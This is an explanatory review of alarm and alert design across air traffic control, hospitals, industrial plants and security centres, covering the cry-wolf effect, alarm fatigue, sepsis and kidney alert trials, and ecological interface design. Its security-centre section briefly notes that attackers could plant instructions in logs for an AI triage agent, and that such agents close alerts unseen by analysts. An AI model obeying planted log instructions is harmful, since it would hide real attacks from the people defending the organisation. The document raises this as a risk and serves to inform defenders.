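Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate at which they are true, is usually a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 70 per cent of alarms are true and both errors are equally harmful, a person who responds to all of them will be right 70 per cent of the time, while a person who responds to a random 70 per cent will be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The person should respond to every alarm if the share of true alarms exceeds A / (A + M), where A is the harm from acting on a false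 alarm and M is the harm from missing a true one, and to none if the share is lower.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true makes more sense if the overseer can check them. If 70 per cent of alarms are true, an overseer who checks every alarm and responds only to the true ones will respond to 70 per cent of them and be right every time. Someone who is guessing could respond at the same rate, so the response rate alone cannot show whether people are guessing or checking.

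Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms when they can and cannot check whether the alarms are true. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm whose positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When at most half of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most left many unanswered. They ignored far fewer when they could check, even if this took more effort. They went back to ignoring alarms when the experimenters gave them more to do at the same time.

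### When an aid is worse than no aid

In a widely cited 2007 paper, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an imperfect aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 70 per cent. They collected 35 comparisons of people with and without an aid, and scored each according to whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77 per cent.

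Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. They estimated the crossing point at 65 per cent, but with a confidence interval from 39 to 72 per cent. All the harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group with very similar tasks, one of which was Dixon's experiment with the joystick and the gauge. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a crossing point.

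Reliability in these analyses means the share of all cases in which the aid was right, including those in which it was correctly silent, so the 70 per cent rule is almost meaningless for rare faults. By this measure, the alert that is false 53 of the 54 times it sounds is 95 per cent reliable, and a broken alert that never sounds would be 99.9 per cent reliable.

Rein and colleagues assessed software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. It exceeded the 65 per cent threshold when they counted every time it was right not to alert, and fell short when they counted none of these. They considered positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, more meaningful to controllers, but in the published experiments they found no reliable relation between this value and how much an aid helped.

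Wickens and Colcombe cite experiments in which people kept depending on aids that were less than about 75 per cent reliable, even when they would have done better by ignoring them.

### Do air traffic controllers ignore true alerts?

People who have received many false alerts may ignore a real one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Air traffic control seems a likely place to find it. Controllers' software warns them when two aircraft are on course to come too close within the next two or three minutes. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of these alerts in US en-route centres were nuisances.

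In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in radar records of 495 alerts from live air traffic. They judged 45 per cent of the alerts false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent. If the effect were present, controllers at centres with more false alerts should have missed more true ones or responded to them later. Those controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), covers five facilities and appears to use largely the same data. It also reports no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close.

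The main reason seems to be that controllers were already watching the traffic, and they often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. In this respect they resembled Manzey's participants who could check their alarms. When a conflict was hard to visualise, the controllers relied more on the absence of an alert but complied less with the alerts that sounded.

A false alert in air traffic control may be less misleading than one in a laboratory. En-route controllers normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft at the same height pass 5.1 nautical miles apart, an alert about them is technically false, but many controllers would want to watch them anyway. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock proposed a "fuzzy" version of signal detection theory in which such a case can count partly as a conflict and partly as a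 non-conflict.

Unanswered alerts alone are poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007) found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. A controller who has already turned one of the aircraft involved also has no need to respond.

The 2009 study compared only a few centres, and the researchers could not vary the false-alarm rates. The records may also have contained few cases in which controllers had overlooked a conflict, which is when they need the alert most. Most alerts at these US centres were true, so the results cannot show how controllers respond when nearly all alerts are false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace over 11 months were false.

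### Alerts that show how likely a fault is

An ordinary alert is either on or off, so the overseer cannot tell a borderline reading from an extreme one. A graded alert, which researchers usually call a likelihood alarm, has several levels, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested a four-level alarm on people who were also doing a tracking task. They concluded that it could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load. The benefit appeared only when the tracking was difficult. The experiment had six participants, though each completed thousands of trials.

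In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk divided 44 students among three alarms in a simulated chemical plant. The students filled in orders for chemicals while software checked 100 containers, about 30 of which were faulty. They had to decide whether to repair each container but could not check it themselves. All three alarms had the same sensitivity, and each sounded 68 times.

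| Alarm | Level and share of alerts that were real | Alerts the students responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level | Red, 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-level | Red, 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow, 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-level | Red, 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber, 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow, 18% | 1 of 34 |

The students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four. They improved by making fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not change reliably. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that students with four levels treated yellow almost like green. An ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might therefore have worked just as well.

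The payment scheme also encouraged students to ignore yellow alerts. They lost two points for an unnecessary repair and two for a missed fault, so they could expect to lose fewer points by ignoring any alert that was real less than half the time. This applied even to the two-level alarm, so students who responded to more than half of its alerts were too cautious. In a plant where a missed fault is far worse than an unnecessary repair, ignoring yellow alerts could be dangerous.

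Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* reports similar results from an earlier experiment with the same simulator. People responded to 99 per cent of the graded system's red alarms and 31 per cent of its yellow warnings, compared with about 70 per cent of ordinary alarms. They also did better at their other task with the graded system, but the later experiment did not confirm this.

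Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit for pilots. Their three-level alert made the pilots no better overall at detecting conflicts, and in the first experiment it made their tracking slightly worse. Unlike the students at the chemical plant, the pilots could see the aircraft for themselves, so they had less need for the software's estimate. The middle level also covered aircraft that would pass at almost exactly the permitted distance. It gave pilots little help with these cases, which they find hardest to judge.

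Designers can also tell people in advance how accurate an alert is. Schuler describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which people made better use of an aid for identifying friendly and enemy targets after learning its positive predictive value. In a different task, Bagheri and Jamieson told people the aid's hit rate and found no improvement. The tasks differed in other ways too, but a hit rate is plainly less useful to someone who has just heard an alert. An overseer who knows only that an alert detects 95 per cent of faults cannot tell that 53 of every 54 alerts are false.

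## Do alerts improve results in hospitals, industrial plants and security centres?

Most of the simulator experiments measured how often people responded correctly to an alert. Hospitals use alerts to reduce deaths and harm among patients, which a correct response does not guarantee. Hospitals provide the strongest evidence because they can use software to randomly select which patients' doctors will see an alert.

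### Trials of reminders and kidney alerts

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 122 controlled trials covering about 1.2 million patients. The trials tested on-screen tools that prompt doctors to give recommended care, such as warnings about drug allergies and reminders to vaccinate. On average, the tools raised the share of patients who received that care by 5.8 percentage points, which would take a typical control group from 39 per cent to about 45 per cent.

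Patients' health improved much less. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results such as reaching a target blood pressure, bleeding or death, the share of patients with a good result rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. A reminder can help patients only as much as the care it recommends, and some kinds of care are only weakly linked to health.

Results varied widely around this average. A quarter of the trials reported improvements in care of 10 to 62 percentage points, and Kwan and colleagues could not explain why these did so well. Tools improved care by about 5 points more if they made doctors give a reason for rejecting the advice, and by about 4 points more if they let doctors carry out the advice from the same screen. These comparisons are between different trials in different clinics, so the features may not have caused the extra improvement.

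Acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in kidney function, seems a good candidate for an alert. It causes no symptoms, so doctors often miss it, but software can detect it from routine blood tests. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested such an alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. For about half the patients, chosen at random, a pop-up appeared when a doctor or anyone else who could write orders opened the record. For the rest, the software logged each alert without showing it.

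The alerts evidently prompted staff to do more, but patients' results did not improve. Staff ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4 per cent of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.8 per cent in the other group, and recorded the diagnosis for 70 per cent, compared with 63 per cent. Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9 per cent in the other group.

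The alerts may have done harm at the two non-teaching hospitals. Among their 765 patients, 15.6 per cent of those in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6 per cent of the others (59 deaths against 33). Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, and the death rate without alerts matched the rate at these hospitals two years earlier. However, the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and the gap shrank when they adjusted for differences between the patients.

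Wilson and colleagues found that extra fluids, medicines, the type of clinician and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. "We don't have one clear culprit," Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021). At the teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert than without it, and across all six hospitals the death rate was 8.9 per cent in both groups. The possible benefit at the larger hospitals therefore deserves consideration alongside the harm at the smaller ones, though the evidence for the benefit is weaker.

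Kidney alerts have looked better in non-randomised studies than in randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten non-randomised studies, of which seven reported better results for patients, while three earlier randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. A hospital that introduces an alert often trains its staff at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the alert from the effects of other changes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis.

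### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it within hours. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model sold by Epic, the American health-records company, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18 per cent of the stays but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an earlier version.

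Later systems have done better, although most of the evidence comes from studies that did not assign alerts at random. One such system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. Those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than those who waited longer. But all these patients had an alert, so the comparison is better evidence about prompt confirmation than about alerts. Clinicians may also confirm an alert sooner when a patient's illness is easier to recognise and treat.

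An alert can appear more effective than it is when care is improving generally. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 National Health Service patients in England from 2010 to 2020. The odds of death were 5 to 12 per cent lower after NHS trusts introduced sepsis screening tools. After the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the fall was statistically significant in only two of the three trusts with such a tool.

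The largest randomised trial discussed here is SCREEN, at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Its sepsis alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team. All wards began with silent alerts, then switched to visible ones in groups, in random order.

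SCREEN's main result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Critical Care Reviews reports that 3.2 per cent of the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 per cent of the 30,613 on wards with silent ones. After adjustment for differences between wards and changes over time, the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with visible alerts (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 23 per cent).

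Adjustment was necessary because most of the visible alerts came later in the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Covid-19 affected 11.8 per cent of patients admitted to wards with visible alerts and 5.2 per cent of the others. The alerts could therefore have reduced deaths even if the raw death rates were equal. The estimated benefit, about one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, depends on how well the model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

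After adjustment, visible alerts were also associated with more patients starting dialysis or similar treatment, having emergency resuscitation calls, and catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can encourage. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. The alerts did change treatment, as doctors gave fluids within 12 hours to 14.4 per cent of patients with a visible alert, compared with 6.8 per cent of those with a silent one.

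Smaller randomised trials disagree about whether alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial at a Thai hospital in which a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent, though the median wait fell by only four minutes. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) tested machine-learning alerts in four children's emergency departments. With alerts, 39.0 per cent of children received both antibiotics and fluids within an hour of suspected sepsis, compared with 38.9 per cent without them. Staff still called the alerts valuable and kept using them after the trial, so their approval is poor evidence that an alert works.

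Randomised trials show that sepsis alerts can speed up treatment in some hospitals. The case that they save lives depends largely on SCREEN's adjusted result.

### The number of alarms

Nurses hear many kinds of alert at once, whereas a trial tests only one. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

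Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent false. Even the alarm for a stopped heart was false two times out of three. One patient, whose heartbeat produced a weak signal in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45 per cent of the alarms. Even if all that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the others were false too.

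Many true alarms needed no treatment either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself.

Doctors also see many warnings when they prescribe. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. Some overrides are reasonable. For example, a doctor may override a warning about two drugs interacting because the patient has taken both safely for years. In a 2014 study of outpatient prescribing, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode about half of the alerts, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

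Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have seen many, most of them of little use. In 2017 Ancker and colleagues found that primary-care clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each extra reminder during a patient's visit. Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when a larger share were repeats. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. They may therefore have been reacting more to the number of reminders and the repeated information than gradually growing numb to alerts. Patients who trigger many reminders also tend to have complicated illnesses, which leave clinicians less time for each reminder.

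Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital in 2015 and timed their responses to monitor alarms. Nurses took longer to respond if they had heard more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This fits alert fatigue, but those nurses may also have been busier, or may have had good reason to expect another false alarm.

It remains uncertain how closely alarm fatigue follows the number of alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that researchers lack evidence on this and have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue. In a survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in reported alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is a weak test, because even the part-time nurses would have heard many alarms.

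### Removing alarms

Hospitals can remove many alarms without better sensors by delaying each alarm briefly and sounding it only if the problem persists. In the cardiac unit that Drew and colleagues studied, 91 per cent of the alarms for one sign of poor blood supply to the heart lasted a minute or less. The sign is medically important only if it lasts at least a minute, so a one-minute delay would have silenced nearly all of them. In 2009 Görges and colleagues estimated that a 19-second delay would remove two-thirds of the alarms that staff in another intensive care unit ignored or that served no purpose.

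Limits set for the individual patient can help as much. One patient in Drew's study had a permanently irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the hospital's standard limit of 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Raising the limit to 150 and setting the irregular-heartbeat alarm to silent would have prevented most of them, but nobody made either change.

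Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that staff on a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center had widened the heart-rate limits for alarms and abolished a class of warning that stopped even if nobody responded. The remaining heart-rate alarms continued until a nurse dealt with them. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent, and staff and patients were more satisfied. Because the study only compared one ward before and after the changes, it cannot show whether they reduced deaths.

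Hospitals can stop minor prescription warnings from interrupting the doctor. In 2009 Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of the interrupting alerts at the hospital that ranked warnings by severity, and 10 per cent at the one that treated them all alike. Part of the difference arose because the first hospital did not let doctors override the most severe warnings, and accepting a warning does not show that the patient avoided harm. Kwan and colleagues found that only 17 of the 122 trials they reviewed had considered alert fatigue in their design, and these did not improve care reliably more than the others.

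### Alarm floods in industry

In a chemical plant or power station, one fault can set off hundreds of alarms because the equipment is connected, which engineers call an alarm flood. If a pump stops, the flow falls, one tank overfills, another runs dry and the temperature rises, and each change can set off its own alarm. Unlike most alarms in intensive care, every alarm in a flood may be true, so making each one more accurate does not help the operator find the cause.

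The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the reactor's pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that there was no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

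The operators did not realise that the valve was open. A high water-level reading misled them into cutting back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The alarm flood, the misleading indicator and the operators' training all made diagnosis harder, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the damage.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Over the next few hours, operators pumped liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, where a weakened pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion,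 or one every 2.4 seconds. Nobody could have read every alarm at that rate, let alone understood it.

Two widely used documents now suggest how many alarms one operator can handle: EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard.

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 alarm in 10 minutes is very likely acceptable; 1 in 5 minutes is manageable | About 150 a day is very likely acceptable; about 300 a day is the most an operator can manage |
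| After a major upset | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes should be manageable; more than 100 is excessive | More than 10 in 10 minutes counts as a flood |

These figures come mainly from surveys of plants and engineers' experience, including a 1998 study by Bransby and Jenkinson for the HSE, rather than from trials that compared accidents or losses at different alarm rates. They are sensible warning levels, but an operator's limit depends on what each alarm requires. Even one alarm every ten minutes would be too many if each took fifteen minutes to check.

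A single bed in the intensive care units in Drew's study produced more audible alarms than the American standard's ideal limit for an operator overseeing a whole section of a plant. A nurse with two such patients would receive more alarms than the standard's maximum.

A plant can also have an acceptable daily average and still have dangerous floods of alarms. An operator who receives 275 alarms in 11 minutes and none for the rest of the day is still within the limit of 300. Engineers therefore also measure the peaks, and program the system to suppress alarms for predictable consequences, such as low flow downstream of a pump that has stopped. However, a suppressed alarm may occasionally have a separate cause.

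### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed analysts who work in these centres. The analysts complained of large numbers of false alarms, but many of these alarms had correctly described what happened. For instance, an alert for a suspicious login might detect a real login by an employee who was travelling. A centre can eliminate such alerts only by giving the software information about the organisation, or by accepting that the software will miss an attacker who behaves like a traveller.

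Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts logged by a working security centre over four years, at rates of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Over the same period, the centre recorded 11 successful attacks. Most alerts came from harmless activity or from attempted attacks that failed. An analyst could not investigate that many alerts, so software has to filter or group them first.

Singh and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 requests that 45 security analysts made to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain unfamiliar commands or improve their writing, and decided for themselves whether something was an attack. Security companies sell AI agents that investigate alerts and close those they judge harmless. In a 2025 test by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 148 analysts investigated two simulated incidents. Those with an AI agent finished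 45 to 61 per cent faster and were more accurate. The agent's maker sponsored the test, which measured the quality of investigations rather than the number of attacks stopped.

When an agent closes alerts by itself, the analyst never sees an attack that the agent wrongly dismisses. An attacker can also influence some of the text in the logs, and could plant instructions there for the language model. A security centre can count the hours it saves much more easily than the attacks it misses, because a missed attack may go undiscovered for months or forever.

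### Why an accurate alert can change nothing

Sometimes nobody can do anything useful about a correctly detected problem. The 12 long episodes of ventricular tachycardia in Drew's study occurred in six patients, three of whom had orders not to be resuscitated. Staff tried to resuscitate the other three, and one survived. Doctors have few proven treatments for kidney injury, and the pop-up in the 2021 trial gave no advice specific to the patient. Wilson's team later tested an alert for patients taking medicines that can damage the kidneys, so doctors had something specific to stop. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that doctors stopped more of these medicines when alerted, in a randomised trial with more than 5,000 patients. Patients' results improved in one subgroup, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than an overall improvement.

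An alert may also reach someone who is in no position to act. The 2021 kidney alert did not go to nurses or pharmacists, who might have measured urine or questioned a prescription. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised project with 598 sepsis patients in which the software flagged the patient's record and also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. But *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes an earlier trial by Wilson's team in which the alert paged both the clinician and a pharmacist, and the patients' care did not change.

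Some hospitals let software call for help without waiting for ward staff to decide. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study in which software that predicts deterioration automatically called the rapid response team, a group of specialists who come to the bedside. Deaths fell by 18 per cent, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). The study found an association, so other changes in care could explain some of the fall. The recently completed SEPTIC trial tests more directly whether it matters who receives an alert. It randomly assigned 25,668 patients to four groups in which alerts went to the nurse, the prescriber, both or neither, according to *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department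 patients* (Veeva).

The timing of an alert matters when staff know what to do but may forget. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a randomised trial of pages sent when a patient was at risk of not receiving sepsis treatment by the three-hour deadline. The pages increased the share of patients who received the recommended care, but the trial was too small to show whether this saved lives. Doctors stopped antibiotics early for many of the patients, some of whom probably did not have a bacterial infection.

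Finally, staff may already know about the problem when an alert appears. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* examined 7,084 emergency patients and found that 22 per cent of the alerts appeared after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. The alerts did not lead doctors to order antibiotics sooner. The designers of a sepsis alert at the University of California San Diego left out obvious cases for this reason, as one of them explains to Brooks.

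However, new information does not always change a decision. ReachMD describes a randomised trial in which emergency doctors saw a score for the patient's risk of death. The score differed from what they expected in about half of the cases, but hospital admissions and lengths of stay were similar whether or not doctors saw the score.

An alert's hit rate overstates its value if it includes patients whom doctors were already treating. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in the Michigan test of Epic's old model, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. About one in 38 of the hospital stays it flagged involved such a patient.

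## What should a real-time display show the person watching it?

After an alert sounds, the overseer still has to find out what is wrong, usually from a display. If no alert sounds, the display may be the only way to notice the fault. Designers can display the same sensor readings in ways that take very different amounts of work to interpret.

### The same facts in a different form

Suppose the methanol tank holds 4,800 litres, the pump draws 40 litres a minute, and the next delivery arrives in 90 minutes. An operator who sees these three numbers has to divide 4,800 by 40 to find that the methanol will last 120 minutes, then compare 120 with 90. If the display instead shows the remaining time as a bar and marks the delivery on the same scale, the operator only has to check whether the bar passes the mark.

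The way a problem is represented can change how hard it is to solve. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, call this the representational effect. For example, multiplying 73 by 27 is easier than multiplying the same numbers written as LXXIII and XXVII. They tested the effect on 18 students with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a person moves three objects of different sizes between three places. Only one object may move at a time, only the largest object in a place may leave, and it may only go where it will be the largest.

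In one version, the objects were oranges on plates, and the students had to remember all three rules. In another, they were rings stacked on poles. Students could not take a ring from under the others, so they had two rules to remember. The last version used full cups of coffee. Placing a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, and students could not move a cup with another on top, so they had one rule to remember.

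The students solved the coffee puzzle faster than the orange puzzle and made fewer errors. Their results with the rings fell in between, but were not reliably worse than with the coffee. Every error broke a rule that the students had to remember, rather than one that the objects enforced. The cups may also have made a good strategy easier to see, because students using them more often began by getting the smallest object to its destination. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports a similar effect with another version of the puzzle, which people solved in half the time when they could move the objects on a screen instead of using pencil and paper.

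Judging by eye can also make exact answers less likely. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, describe an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people either judged a size by eye or calculated it. More people got the exact answer by calculating, but the spread of their answers was over ten times as wide because some were badly wrong. A graphic therefore suits a quick check, but an operator who needs an exact value also needs the number.

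### Showing the constraints of a process

Control rooms have traditionally given each sensor its own dial or number. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) illustrate the problem with this by imagining a person who ties a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms. The person cannot see the shoe, only 15 gauges that give the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. If a lace snapped, the person would have great trouble telling from the gauges.

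Real control rooms still had this problem decades later. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* (Schwartz, Ikuma and Harvey, 2015) found no system that helped operators make decisions at the petrochemical plants visited for the study. The systems supplied data, and the operators had to combine it themselves.

Vicente and Rasmussen's alternative, ecological interface design, makes the constraints of a process visible. A constraint is a relationship that holds as long as the plant works properly, such as the water in a tank rising when more flows in than out. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator who can see all the important ones has a chance of noticing a fault that nobody foresaw. A display designed around a list of known faults gives no such help with faults that aren't on the list. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist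 James Gibson's work on how people and animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

To test the idea, Vicente built DURESS, a simulated water-heating plant. Two streams of water can each feed either of two reservoirs. The operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, while supplying as much water as outside users demand. The valves and heaters take time to have an effect, and heating an empty reservoir damages it.

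To find the constraints, the designer describes the plant at five levels, which together form an abstraction hierarchy.

| Level | What it covers in DURESS | What a leaking reservoir changes |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supplying enough water at the right temperature | The reservoir eventually runs too low to meet demand |
| Abstract function | The balances of mass and energy | Stored water and energy fall more than the measured flows explain |
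| Generalised function | Heating, cooling, moving and storing water | The reservoir no longer stores all the water it receives |
| Physical function | The settings and condition of valves, pumps, heaters and reservoirs | The reservoir has a hole |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like | Water appears on the floor |

Moving down a level explains how the plant does something, and moving up explains why. An operator can therefore narrow the search for the cause of a wrong temperature, ignoring most of the plant at each step. Temperature depends on how much energy and how much water the reservoir holds, so the operator first checks which of these has changed. If the energy has changed, the operator compares how much is entering with how much is leaving. If too little is entering, the cause is either the heater or the incoming water.

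### How a balance graphic exposes a leak

The conventional DURESS display is a diagram of pipes and equipment with the settings, temperatures and water levels. The ecological display adds the flows and a graphic for each balance. For mass, the rule is

rate of change of volume = (inflow − outflow) / density

where the flows are in kilograms per second. The graphic represents this rule as a kind of funnel. The width of the top shows the inflow, the width of the bottom shows the outflow, and a line joins the two beside a scale for the water level. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay still. If the bottom is wider than the top, the line leans and the level should fall, at a rate that matches the slope.

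Suppose a reservoir contains 4,000 litres of water, with 8 litres a second flowing in and 8 litres a second leaving through the outlet pipe. An alarm sounds if the volume drops to 2,500 litres. The reservoir then springs a leak of half a litre a second. The flow meters still read 8 litres a second in and out, but the reservoir is losing 30 litres a minute, so the alarm will not sound for 50 minutes.

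The temperature will not reveal the leak either, because the escaping water takes its own heat with it and the heater still adds just enough to warm the incoming water. On a conventional display, every reading looks normal until the level gets low. On the funnel graphic for mass, the line is vertical but the level is sinking, which cannot happen in an intact reservoir. The energy graphic shows the same contradiction, with stored energy falling although the inputs and outputs match. If the heater had failed instead, the energy line would lean and the mass graphic would look normal.

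The operator still has to notice that a vertical line and a slowly falling level contradict each other, which may be hard when the leak is small. Software could make the same comparison and sound an alert. Vicente and Rasmussen mention that control engineers have built such systems, but their own design leaves the diagnosis to the operator.

### Comparisons in process plants

In the first DURESS experiment, people watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds, then recalled the readings and said what, if anything, was wrong. They had little practice and no feedback. Some were novices, and *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design* describes the others as experts in the theory of heat and fluid flow. Vicente and Rasmussen report that diagnosis was better with the ecological display, mainly among the experts. People who diagnosed well also tended to remember the higher-level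 variables, such as flows and energy, but memory for valve and heater settings was not reliably related to diagnosis.

The ecological display showed everything on the conventional one plus these higher-level variables, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the graphics from the benefit of the extra information. Separating them would require a third display that gave all the same values as plain numbers.

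*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a six-month comparison on a later version of DURESS. People started up, ran and shut down the plant, and dealt with routine and unusual faults. Those with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner, though individuals differed substantially. The benefit evidently did not depend on the display's novelty.

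Ecological displays have also helped professional operators. In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007), operators dealt with abnormal events in an industrial simulator faster and with fewer control actions when they used ecological displays than when they used the plant's existing ones. One of the ecological displays also included information about particular tasks, which the original ecological interface design method leaves out.

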